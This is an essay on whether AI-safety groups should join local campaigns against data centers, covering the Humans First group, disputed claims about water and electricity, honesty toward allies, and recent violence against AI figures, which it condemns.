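The magazine Reason comes close to making the charge in a headline that says Sanders wants a pause "To Stop the Economy From Growing Too Much". Reason's *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* argues that he worries the investments will succeed, because success would mean profits for investors and machines doing people's jobs. But it quotes Sanders giving other reasons, that democracy needs time to catch up and that the benefits should go to everyone. Someone who wants to share the proceeds of growth doesn't necessarily want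 less of it. His bill would also lift the pause once Congress met the bill's conditions.

City Journal makes a broader accusation, that left-wing groups are using data centers to draw ordinary people into campaigns against capitalism and technology. It names the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the Latino group Mijente and the Native environmental group Honor the Earth, among others. Most of what it describes isn't degrowth, a word it doesn't use. DSA chapters complain about utility bills and corporate power, and in Tucson they want public ownership of the electric company, which can sell just as much electricity under public ownership as under private. Mijente objected to the role of data centers in immigration enforcement. A safety group may still want nothing to do with these left-wing aims.

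The campaigns' demands mostly assume that something will get built, and a movement devoted to shrinking the economy wouldn't make them. In August, New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez toured the state with Food & Water Watch to promote her data center bill. Her office's *The NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour* lists what the bill would require: public participation, renewable energy, labor standards, and separate water and energy rates for data centers. The groups behind the July 18 protests wanted union jobs.

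None of the main campaign groups has made degrowth its platform. Some of their members probably believe in it, especially in DSA's ecosocialist wing, where people disagree about growth. A safety group can find out whether a potential partner holds this view by asking if it would accept the data center if the facility ran on clean power, covered its own costs and only stored hospital records. A partner that says no is objecting to energy use or to industry, and the two groups will have trouble agreeing on when to stop campaigning.

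City Journal also quotes one activist calling for people to burn down AI data centers, and says another appeared to justify a shooting at a city council member's home. This is a more serious problem than degrowth. Neither activist speaks for a large campaign, but PauseAI's ban on breaking the law would mean little if the group shared a platform with people like them.

### The short life of a nonpartisan Humans First

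Safety advocates have already tried to build a bipartisan movement, called Humans First. It began with Joe Allen, a writer and editor for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, who distrusts Silicon Valley's dream of using technology to transcend human nature. In 2025 he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and lobbying on AI risk. Allen doesn't share their belief that AI could ruin everyone, according to Transformer, but he thought their warnings could support a popular movement.

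Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026. CAIS incubated the group and gave it a startup loan, which it was supposed to repay from donations. It launched in March with a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer. Kremer had organized early protests for the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and government spending that emerged in 2009. She later helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack.

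That March, dozens of people gathered in a New York church hall to hear from both sides. Allen represented the MAGA conservatives, and one of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the climate group Sunrise Movement. The experiment ended exactly a month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), when Humans First announced that it was now a group of grassroots conservatives fighting for an "America First AI policy," with Kremer in charge.

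Kremer says the two sides work and talk too differently, and that her supporters wouldn't trust a leader who was officially tied to people who hate Trump. But Transformer reports that attacks on the group's origins also seem to have played a large part. Trump listened to several of the critics, including Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Allen left over the change because he didn't want to belong to a partisan group. The left wing was supposed to become a separate organization, but by August nobody had finished setting it up, and McCoy had also left. The attacks continued. In May, Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of a pro-AI super PAC, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

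Kremer did deliver something safety advocates badly wanted. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking Trump to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. PauseAI would have had no chance of getting those signatures. The letter also did more for AI safety than most data center protests, because it was about the models.

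### July 18

Humans First then turned to data centers. On July 18 it coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Texas had the most, with 18, and Georgia had 11. A month earlier, Axios had reported only 13 planned locations.

Many of the crowds were small. About a dozen people came in Atlanta and another dozen in Tyler, Texas. Around 50 turned out in the California desert in temperatures above 100 degrees, and Transformer's reporter counted more than 30 in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Nobody had a national total. If those four crowds were typical, between 2,000 and 7,000 people took part, which would still be at least ten times as many as at the largest AI safety protest in the country.

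In Kenilworth, the protesters who marched to the site of a planned CoreWeave data center included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both. A *New York Post* writer at the scene thought they looked like "mostly lefties," according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, didn't know that Kremer had helped organize January 6 until a journalist told her that day. Some progressives had already written to Spaziani with worries about the group, which she brushed off because her focus was the data center. The protesters Transformer interviewed apparently knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

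The groups involved in the July 18 protests wanted more openness from developers, protection for water and health, local benefits such as union jobs, and a way to punish broken promises. They weren't protesting for a moratorium, and Kremer and some of the organizers told Reuters they didn't support halts like New York's. When she announced the protests, Kremer denounced "the dangerous AI systems being built within" data centers, and she has said elsewhere that AI could wipe us off the planet. But none of the demands addressed that concern, so a developer could have met them all and still trained any AI system it liked.

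Crowd size is a poor measure of what an alliance achieves for AI safety. The day gave Humans First a national reputation among conservatives who dislike data centers, but it may not have caused any delay or won any concession on AI models. It could still help safety advocates if Kremer mobilizes those conservatives when Congress votes on a frontier AI bill.

### Is it astroturfing?

In March the writer Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of astroturfing, which means presenting an organized or funded campaign as spontaneous local protest, in his article "Built to Deceive." Andreessen, Sacks and Elon Musk drew attention to his claims, according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*.

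Schachtel's charge is based on funding links. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had donated more than $10.5 million to CAIS as of early 2024. Coefficient Giving's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has also invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz are both part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. CAIS then lent money to Humans First. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he hadn't given to CAIS for several years. She told Transformer that the CAIS loan was still unpaid, but wouldn't say how large it was. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

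Other conservatives complained about the group's tools. Berrien reported in *Fake MAGA?* that it was setting up protests through a left-wing organizing network, and a researcher at a conservative watchdog objected to its use of a progressive fundraising platform. One Republican consultant claimed, apparently falsely, that AI had generated the people in a photo of the group's protesters.

The accusation is wrong about the protesters. Spaziani and her neighbors were already going to borough council meetings about data centers before they joined Humans First, which had invited local groups to sign up. There is no record that Humans First paid for the Facebook ads Spaziani saw. One woman in Kenilworth dragged an oxygen tank through a flood for the cause, which someone who didn't believe in it would be unlikely to do for pay.

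The accusation is closer to the truth about the national organization. CAIS, a nonprofit worried about AI risk, decided that conservatives needed a movement, looked for someone to lead it and lent it money. The New Republic calls this coalition-building rather than deceit, which seems right about CAIS's motives. But Humans First describes itself as grassroots while keeping the size of its founding loan secret, so critics can suggest any figure they like. CAIS or Humans First could have prevented much of this by publishing the amount, the terms and the lender's name at launch.

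The secrecy also puts the residents at risk of being discredited. A developer can now say that a tech billionaire is funding the opponents of a rezoning, and people like Spaziani will have to answer for a loan they had never heard of.

### The bus tour

On August 20, Kylie Kremer of Humans First announced a national "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. She argued that residents were subsidizing rich corporations without having a say (Parks, 2026, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*). The tour went through important midterm states and stopped in Lincoln, Illinois, in late September (Raju, 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*). On September 30 it reached Brigham City, Utah, near the 40,000-acre project, where speakers urged people to get involved in planning decisions. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* shows Kremer posing with a cardboard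 cutout of Kevin O'Leary, the celebrity investor behind the project.

Amy Kremer is also a member of the Republican National Committee for Georgia. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to make things harder for Republicans in close races caught between Trump and their voters. The tour is encouraging for anyone worried about polarization, because a party official was telling Republicans, in public and in an election year, that they could oppose Trump's position and still be loyal to him.

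No one can say whether it changed any votes. Republicans lost heavily in November, but Trump's unpopularity and expensive electricity could also explain that. Afterward, 57% of voters still opposed local data center construction, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. Some Republicans may conclude that Kremer was right about data centers. Others may blame her for helping Democrats, which would make it harder for the next conservative who wants to criticize AI companies.

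### Separate groups, one group or neither

Safety advocates who want to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did, can support separate groups for the left and right, build one nonpartisan group, or stay out of campaigns against data centers.

Separate groups let conservatives hear about AI from someone they already trust. Kremer's letter is good evidence that this works. The two groups don't need to like each other or give the same reasons, as long as they ask for the same law. But each group may learn to please its own side. A conservative group may get more applause for attacking Democrats than for supporting a bill that Democrats wrote, and the same may be true of a progressive group and Republicans. This approach is failing if the two groups back competing AI bills, if their leaders can't name a demand they share, or if only one of the groups exists. By the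 last test, Humans First was already in trouble in August.

A single nonpartisan group can make one set of demands and offer it to any legislator. PauseAI US is trying something like this with its big tent. Such a group also has less to hide, because it doesn't have to explain why one donor is funding two groups that claim to be opponents. Humans First was nonpartisan for a month, which is too short a trial to prove much, though it is often treated as proof that the idea can't work. People close to the president were also attacking the group, for reasons that had little to do with its having a left wing. The warning signs that a group is becoming partisan appear gradually. Its speakers, staff and donors start to come from one party, then Republicans stop accepting invitations, and eventually the group still calls itself nonpartisan but no longer is.

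Local campaigns have found it easier to stay nonpartisan. The crowd in Kenilworth was politically mixed because everyone there wanted to stop the same building, whether or not they agreed about Trump. A safety group that joined a campaign like that would have a nonpartisan coalition already in place. It would still need to check who the national sponsor was, which Spaziani didn't do.

Staying out of data center campaigns protects a group from being judged by its allies' reputations and from having to defend arguments about water that it doesn't believe. It is probably the right choice for an organization whose main work is briefing Republican legislators, who may be getting calls from both Kremer and the White House. But it can't keep AI and data centers separate, because politicians in both parties already talk about them together. If support for frontier AI bills divides along party lines,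 the groups that stayed out will have given up the campaigns' supporters without keeping AI safety bipartisan.

Most groups would do best to work with politically mixed local campaigns, and to back a national one only when it has well-known supporters from both parties or an equally serious partner on the other side. Sanders's bill doesn't meet that standard yet. A Republican co-sponsor would do more to change that than any rewording of the bill's findings, and a safety group with conservative allies could help find one.

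## What to say when allies rely on arguments you reject

A safety advocate who joins a local campaign against a data center will eventually hear an ally make a claim she thinks is false, probably about water. She can repeat it, say nothing or object. She should check the claim first, because some of the neighbors' complaints are sounder than their critics admit.

### Which common claims hold up

Most claims that data centers are draining the country's water are wrong. In 2023, American data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons, and the power plants supplying them consumed another 211 billion. The combined amount was less than 1% of national water consumption, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026). ITIF is a think tank friendly to the tech industry, but the two gallon figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centers have grown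 since then, but even if their water use had tripled, their share would be under 3%. They take about 0.3% of the public water supply, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*.

Careful people also get data centers' water use wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) repeats a water utility trade body's estimate that direct use alone is about 2% of national consumption. It is under 0.1% by the Berkeley numbers.

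Claims about one town's water can be much stronger. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compared 65 large data centers and found that the typical one took 121,000 gallons a day. That is nearly seven times as much as a large office building, though the industry often says the two are about the same. Demand on the hottest days can be 3 to 30 times the average. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that the peak at some planned sites could reach 8 million gallons a day, which the local water system has to be able to supply. A resident who says a data center could strain the town's system in August may well be right, depending on how the developer plans to cool it.

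AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* goes further and says that a single data center consumes as much water as a city of 50,000 people. At about 80 gallons per person a day, that matches the highest water use among the 65 sites. The typical site used as much water as about 1,500 people.

Electricity costs are a better general complaint. Even Masley, in *The AI water issue is fake*, mentions "very real problems with electricity use." The clearest evidence comes from the regional grid operator PJM, whose customers all pay a capacity charge meant to ensure there are enough power plants for the busiest hours. Through this charge alone, existing and expected data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour of PJM's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). If utilities passed that on evenly, it would add about $9 to the monthly bill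 of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month. Utility Dive also reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes 46% of all capacity charges in the last four auctions to data centers.

The whole region shares the electricity costs that data centers add, so a data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (2026), which covers 24 states through 2024, finds that having a data center nearby added only about $2 a month to a typical bill, and that even this difference disappeared after controls for other factors. New data centers may take four or five years to affect local bills, so later figures could be worse. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group that blames data centers for higher bills, warns residents that blocking one nearby won't protect them. An advocate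 can honestly say that data centers have raised the region's bills, but can't promise that voting against one will lower the town's bills.

Local air pollution is also a strong complaint where a developer burns gas on site, as xAI does near Memphis. The complaint applies much less to a data center that runs on grid power.

### Lying, misleading and standing nearby

There is a lot of room between repeating a false claim and denouncing it.

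| Conduct | Example | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a claim you think is false | Telling the board that the aquifer will run dry | No, it is a lie |
| Staying silent while an ally makes the claim | Sitting in the audience while a neighbor says it | Usually, unless people would take your silence as agreement |
| Marching for your own stated reasons | Carrying a sign about AI risk at a protest about water | Yes |
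| Correcting allies in public | Telling the board that your neighbor has the figure wrong | Yes, but it may end the alliance |

Lying is saying something you believe is false to make other people believe it. A neighbor who repeats a wrong figure in good faith has only made a mistake. A group that signs a joint letter repeats its claims, unless it publicly states which ones it doesn't accept.

Silence is harder to judge because its effect depends on the advocate's role. If she is one of a hundred people in the audience, she misleads nobody by keeping quiet while a neighbor exaggerates. But if she is the campaign's spokesperson or technical expert, people will assume she has checked its figures.

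People can also mislead with true statements. Food & Water Watch's *Don't Be Fooled! 7 Data Center Greenwashing Lies* (2026) says that data centers threaten local water supplies and cites xAI's Memphis site, which draws 30,000 gallons a day from the aquifer. An average large hospital building uses more than twice that, according to Cooley and Shimabuku's figures. Food & Water Watch may sincerely see a threat, and if so, it isn't lying. But a safety advocate who knew the hospital figure and used the Memphis figure to frighten people would be misleading them.

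Meta has registered to use more than 23 million gallons of water a day at its Louisiana data center but says it will average 1.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. Opponents and Meta could each mislead people by quoting only the number that helps their case.

A campaign can spread a false claim by reporting that other people believe it. In *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, Masley accuses the left-leaning outlet of stringing together residents' false claims so that it can say it is only sharing what ordinary people think. A safety group that shared such a clip without comment would be doing much the same.

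Marching beside people who say false things is not deception if you are clear about your own reason for marching. Your presence may still help them, which is what bothered Phil Hazelden about the London march, but that is a reason to choose protests carefully.

### Masley's case for strict honesty

Masley wants at least some people in AI safety to tell the public, "We will not be one of the groups abjectly bullshitting you." His main reason is that they are already asking people to believe something that sounds like science fiction. Listeners often suspect, with good reason, that someone with an extreme belief will use it as an excuse to break ordinary rules. A group that lies about how much water data centers use, which anyone can look up, confirms that suspicion and gives people little reason to trust its claims about extinction, which they can't check.

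Masley also thinks society will need an open debate to handle AI well. He asks readers to imagine living in the 1930s and realizing that nuclear weapons might be possible. If one side won converts with tricks, its rivals would have every reason to do the same. People would end up in hostile camps, too committed to adjust when the weapons arrived. He doesn't think anyone understands AI risk well enough to lock the public into one view of it.

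False claims also affect who joins. AI safety depends on people who can reason under great uncertainty and change their minds. Masley expects bad statistics to attract people who think lazily about AI, some of whom won't question the statistics later. He wants groups to stop using the water claims to recruit, but he doesn't want to shun anyone who once believed them.

His most unusual argument is that environmental myths lead people to think AI is useless. He kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they had heard it was terrible for the environment. He thinks it is hard to believe both that a prompt wastes a shocking amount of energy and that it does something powerful. People who decide that AI is a wasteful toy won't worry about it taking over, and if they refuse to use it, they won't see how fast it is improving.

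Finally, he wants the public to distinguish AI safety from general anger at AI. He has worried about AI since 2016, and it pained him last year when a panelist asked whether effective altruists were just "hopping on the AI bandwagon."

Masley says that, to his knowledge, no safety group is spreading the false figures, and that most people he knows in the field will patiently explain what is wrong with the water claims if asked. Nobody senior has told him to keep quiet for the sake of slowing AI. He might not hear about a volunteer's speech in a small township, but he has followed this debate closely enough that his report is some evidence.

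Masley's argument about trust is his most convincing, especially at a hearing where the developer's engineer can correct a false number on the spot. His argument about uselessness is weaker because it rests mostly on conversations he has had, and Bernie Sanders, who worries about both water and human extinction, is a counterexample. Masley also admits that he may believe all this because it suits his work rebutting claims about data centers. One sympathetic reader replied that people make things up about effective altruists anyway, and found it hard to show that their honesty had helped them much.

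### What corrections can cost

People in a coalition usually have different reasons for supporting the same goal. A climate group trying to stop a coal plant would be foolish to turn away residents who only want to protect the view from their homes, and few people would accuse the group of pretending to care about the view. If safety advocates had to agree with every argument made at a protest, they could rarely join one organized by others.

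Public corrections can also sound contemptuous. A resident who has spent months fighting a company that won't give its name may well hear a newcomer's correction of her water figure as an educated outsider calling her stupid. The figure may not be her real objection, either. In Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026), Sarah Porter, who runs a water policy center at Arizona State University, calls water worries largely a "substitute" for concerns about a fast-developing industry. If Porter is right, correcting the number won't address the distrust behind it, and a safety advocate would learn more by asking about that distrust.

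The industry will also use the corrections. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a lobbying group co-chaired by Kyrsten Sinema, approvingly shared one of Masley's posts, according to Undark (2025). The coalition's leaders have also called data centers' water use "minimal and often recycled," which is misleading too, because about three quarters of the water in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample was drinking water. A safety group that corrects its allies should correct the industry just as readily, or its allies will reasonably wonder whether it sides with the industry.

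Some safety advocates accept the environmental arguments. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI lists resource use among her objections to AI, and others see the industry's pollution and its push for more powerful models as parts of the same danger. They are sincere when they talk about water, even if they get a number wrong. A group with members like these can require everyone to check their figures, but it shouldn't call members dishonest for disagreeing with Masley about the environmental case.

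Most of these problems come from correcting people in public, and raising the error privately with the organizer before the hearing causes far fewer. The organizer is more likely to accept the correction if it comes with a stronger argument. For example, the campaign could demand to know how much water the project would take on the hottest day of the year, instead of saying that it will drain the aquifer. A public correction makes sense when the group itself spread the error, when officials are about to rely on it, or when someone asks directly.

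### Agreeing on a demand without agreeing on the reasons

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how judges often agree on the result of a case, and on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about deeper principles. When they can't agree on something abstract, they look for agreement on something more specific. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of a law protecting endangered species, which people can support because they think we have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine.

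Sunstein thinks that leaving deep disagreements alone can show respect, but he considers it fair to contest convictions based on "demonstrable errors of fact or logic." The same distinction works well at a data center hearing. A safety advocate doesn't need to argue with a neighbor about whether economic growth is good or whether farmland should stay farmland forever. But if the neighbor is wrong about how many gallons of water a building will use, the advocate can correct the error without being disrespectful, because that is a question of fact.

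*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy. It argues that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers should work together on particular policies, each side keeping its own reasons. It contrasts two earlier cases. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s, and the field became known for a caricature of the dispute. Scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses.

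Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement is hard to resolve and the shared problem is urgent. A safety group can therefore put off the argument about whether superintelligence is coming soon, because that question is hard to resolve. It has no good excuse for putting off the argument about water, because anyone can look up the national figures in an afternoon.

They also warn that these agreements can break down suddenly when circumstances change, and can cut short a conversation that would have changed someone's mind. The second problem matters a lot to a group that hopes to recruit, since neighbors who never hear about AI risk can't start to worry about it. A third danger is that a vague demand, such as one for "responsible data centers", could mean almost anything. Campaigners could instead demand that the developer publish its water contract, its power contract and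 the name of the company using the building, and then check whether it had. The neighbors would learn what the project might cost them, and safety advocates would learn more about where companies may be training their models. The demand would also require a real change, because water contracts can include secrecy terms.

### A statement for a zoning hearing

Suppose a developer wants to rezone a field for a data center in a town on PJM's grid and won't name the company that will use it. A volunteer with an AI safety group lives nearby and has two minutes to speak. She could say this:

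> I'm Dana. I live on Mill Road and volunteer with an AI safety group. Please don't approve this rezoning until the developer tells us which company will use the building and whether it will train AI models there. I'm here because I think AI companies are building systems they may not be able to control. One town can't stop that, but you can ask questions before this data center is built. Some of my neighbors oppose it for other reasons, and I don't share all of them. I do agree that we should see the water contract, including the most water the site could use on the hottest day. Data centers have already pushed up electricity costs across our region. Turning this one down won't fix that, but we should know who will pay for any new power lines it needs.

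Small changes would make this misleading.

| Change | What listeners would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| She cuts the paragraph about AI companies | She came because of water and electricity bills |
| She introduces herself as "just a neighbor" | No outside group is involved |
| She adds that a data center can use as much water as a city of 50,000 | This one probably would |
| She says her neighbors fear their wells will run dry, though she doubts it | She thinks they are right |
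| She says a no vote will protect household bills | The town can escape the region's costs by refusing |

If she knew the evidence on bills, promising to protect them would be a lie. Most of the other changes are more tempting, because each sentence would still be true. If she hid her group, her neighbors would also have to answer for it later, as the people in Kenilworth had to answer for Humans First's loan.

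She doesn't have to use the word "extinction," rebut the neighbor who spoke before her, or volunteer that blocking one ordinary data center would hardly delay AI. But she would be misleading the board if she told it that a no vote would meaningfully slow AI.

A planning board deals with land use, so complaints about water will probably carry more weight there than fears about AI. That is a good reason for an advocate to ask for things the board can require, such as contracts and peak water figures, but it doesn't justify hiding her motive or inventing a worry about wells. If a board member asks whether she thinks the project will run the wells dry, she should say she hasn't seen evidence of it and ask again for the peak water figure. She should also tell her neighbors before the meeting that she will answer this way.

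## Setting the terms of an alliance

A safety group should settle the terms of an alliance before it joins a coalition or pays for a local group's lawyer, because other people then start to depend on it and leaving can hurt them. A group that only sends one volunteer to a zoning hearing can stop whenever it likes.

### From sharing information to funding the campaign

| Form of cooperation | What the safety group gains | What it costs | What it commits the group to |
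|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Goodwill and a first conversation | A few days of research | Getting the facts right |
| Speaking at a hearing under its own name | A public record of its reasons | Some annoyed neighbors | Nothing after that night |
| Cosponsoring one event | A bigger crowd and more press | Association with every speaker | The event's stated demand |
| Joining a standing coalition | Access to experienced organizers | Control over the message | The coalition's platform, even if it changes |
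| Funding local groups | Influence over whether a campaign survives | Money and accusations of astroturfing | Disclosure, and not vanishing halfway through |

Sharing information is the easiest form of cooperation to start with. AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* is a toolkit for organizers who don't know what to demand. It offers the strongest policy first, then weaker protections to fall back on, and organizers can use it without joining anything. A safety group could write a similar guide to who is likely to use a data center and for what. In Festus, Missouri, residents voted out every council member who had approved a $6 billion data center, and in April 2026 the public still didn't know which company would operate it, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*.

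Cosponsoring an event is riskier because the speakers can draw attention away from the demand, as PauseAI learned in London. But the commitment ends with the event, unlike membership in a coalition.

The Stop Data Centers Coalition launched in June 2026 with the slogan "No New Data Centers!" It wants a national halt and supports the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that one member worked with communities that stopped at least a dozen proposed data centers in Indiana, and that another helped pass at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina. But a safety group would be one of more than 500 members, and none of the eight organizations that Food & Water Watch names on the coordinating committee works mainly on AI safety. A group that objects only to frontier training campuses, or that would trade a halt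 for inspections, can't honestly endorse the coalition's slogan, but it could still work with one of the members in one county.

Residents may need money most. Saline Township settled with its developer partly because its insurance covered only $500,000 of a lawsuit. But the campaigns' critics are already looking for outside funders. Food & Water Watch complains of reports that the Chinese Communist Party is behind the opposition, and Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile newsletter's attack on Humans First, accuses effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement. A secret donation from a safety donor would give such accusations some factual basis. A donor should publish the amount and pay for something specific, such as an engineer's review of the water plan. The donor should also avoid supplying most of a local group's budget, because residents would then find it hard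 to ignore the donor's advice.

### Adding an AI safety clause to a local ban

Some safety advocates would like county bans on data centers to include a clause against releasing untested AI models in the county, mainly to get people talking about AI risk.

A county almost certainly couldn't enforce a ban on "untested" models. Its powers come from the state and mostly concern land use. A model released online reaches every county at once, and no county has staff who could test it. The ban would also forbid very little until somebody wrote a testing standard, because every leading developer tests its models somehow.

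If the county's ban on new data centers works, a clause about what happens inside them will have nothing to apply to. Safety conditions make more sense in an agreement that allows a data center to be built, where the developer could promise to disclose who will use it and to let evaluators in.

The publicity might not come either. Port Washington, Wisconsin, has a 1.3-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI under construction. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* reports that voters there decided by two to one that the city needs their approval before it gives large projects tax incentives, and that business groups challenged the measure in court. Those groups had money at stake, but a company with no plans in a county could ignore a clause that nobody can enforce, and there would be no lawsuit to report on. If someone did sue, local taxpayers would pay for the defense, and a judge might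 throw out the ban along with the clause. A severability provision, meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part, would reduce that risk.

A statewide ballot measure would reach more people but take much more work. Organizers of an Ohio constitutional amendment against data centers above 25 megawatts needed more than 400,000 signatures to get it on the ballot. An extra clause can also endanger the whole measure. California, for example, doesn't allow an initiative to cover more than one subject, although its courts interpret the rule generously.

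Even if it failed, a data center measure with an AI safety clause would put AI risk before every voter. But voters favored tighter control in nearly all of the local data center measures they decided in 2026, so if one with a safety clause lost, politicians would reasonably blame the clause. A win wouldn't show whether voters had noticed it. A separate advisory question about AI models alone would be a better test, and it would give safety advocates a result to quote without endangering their neighbors' data center ban. Some states, including Illinois, let local governments put nonbinding questions to voters.

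Local partners have little reason to want the clause in the ban itself. Rogers (2026) reports in *The data center fight is going global* that the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized experiment testing 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 people. Environmental harm was the best predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last. Anger, rather than fear, was the emotion most strongly associated with action. An organizer who has filled a hall with people angry about a substation may not see what a clause about superintelligence adds. A safety group could make the request more reasonable by paying for the legal review and promising to drop the clause if the county's attorney thinks it endangers the ban.

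### What the partners stand to lose

A safety group can offer residents help that is hard to find elsewhere. It may be able to work out a site's eventual size from permits, pay for an expert witness, or reach employees of the company that will rent the building.

The main drawback for residents is a loss of focus. A board deciding on a noise limit may stop listening when speakers turn to superintelligence, and the developer's lawyer can portray all the opponents as sharing the most unusual views among them. If the safety group wants to hold out for limits on AI, as in the Southaven example, residents could also lose a settlement they would have accepted.

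Construction unions often want data centers built. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes construction workers who are getting jobs from the boom and office workers who fear that AI will take theirs. In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction. A contractors' survey estimates that union workers do about a third of this construction, three times their share of construction as a whole. OpenAI's campus in Saline Township had roughly 700 union tradespeople on site this summer.

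A safety group can't expect these workers to support a moratorium, and they would probably testify against one, but it might agree with them on conditions. Jacobin argues that public anger has put the building unions in a good position to make demands of AI companies, including on safety. A union negotiating its next agreement with OpenAI could ask for evaluators to have access to the finished building, which wouldn't take any work away from its members. There is no sign that any building union has asked for this, but a safety group could propose it to the electricians.

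### Violence

Early on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a local data center. The shots woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son but hurt neither, and a note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS," according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Gibson kept supporting the project. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) notes that opposition in the county had never turned violent before.

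Four days later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then walked to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, he had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Safety advocates tend to worry about being linked to an angry neighbor with a gun, but the attack on Altman gives the neighbors just as much reason to worry about being linked to safety advocates.

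The third attack came on September 15, when about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. A conference that Mila had helped organize was due to start hours later, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one message read "burn the data centers" and that vandals also hit an AI company's building nearby. Police arrested a woman and later released her without conditions. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known people warning about AI and has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

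Safety groups quickly condemned the attack on Altman. The Future of Life Institute's president called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). PauseAI and Stop AI also said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

PauseAI had more to explain because the suspect had used its public chat server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages over about two years, received one warning and never attended an event. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator started deleting his messages, which was routine after a ban, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might need them. Publishing all this was a good decision, since reporters would have found the messages anyway.

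No safety group seems to have made a similar statement about Indianapolis or Montreal. That is understandable for groups with no part in those disputes, but a group allied with a local campaign would have to respond within hours. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) finds that some of the most threatening anti-AI rhetoric surrounds local decisions on data centers, where such a group would be working.

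Careless talk can also end a partnership. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to run public engagement. Transformer reports that clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by setting fire to the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

A rule against violence should also cover attacks on property. *You can't trust violence*, an essay written for people worried about AI, argues that much of the public already counts such attacks as violence, that they can escalate, and that it is hard to set fire to a building without endangering someone. But the rule shouldn't exclude everyone who has been arrested, since someone who refuses to give up the microphone at a meeting hasn't threatened anybody. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests,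 reported threats*, describe both officials receiving threats and residents getting arrested at public meetings.

### Do extremists make moderates look better?

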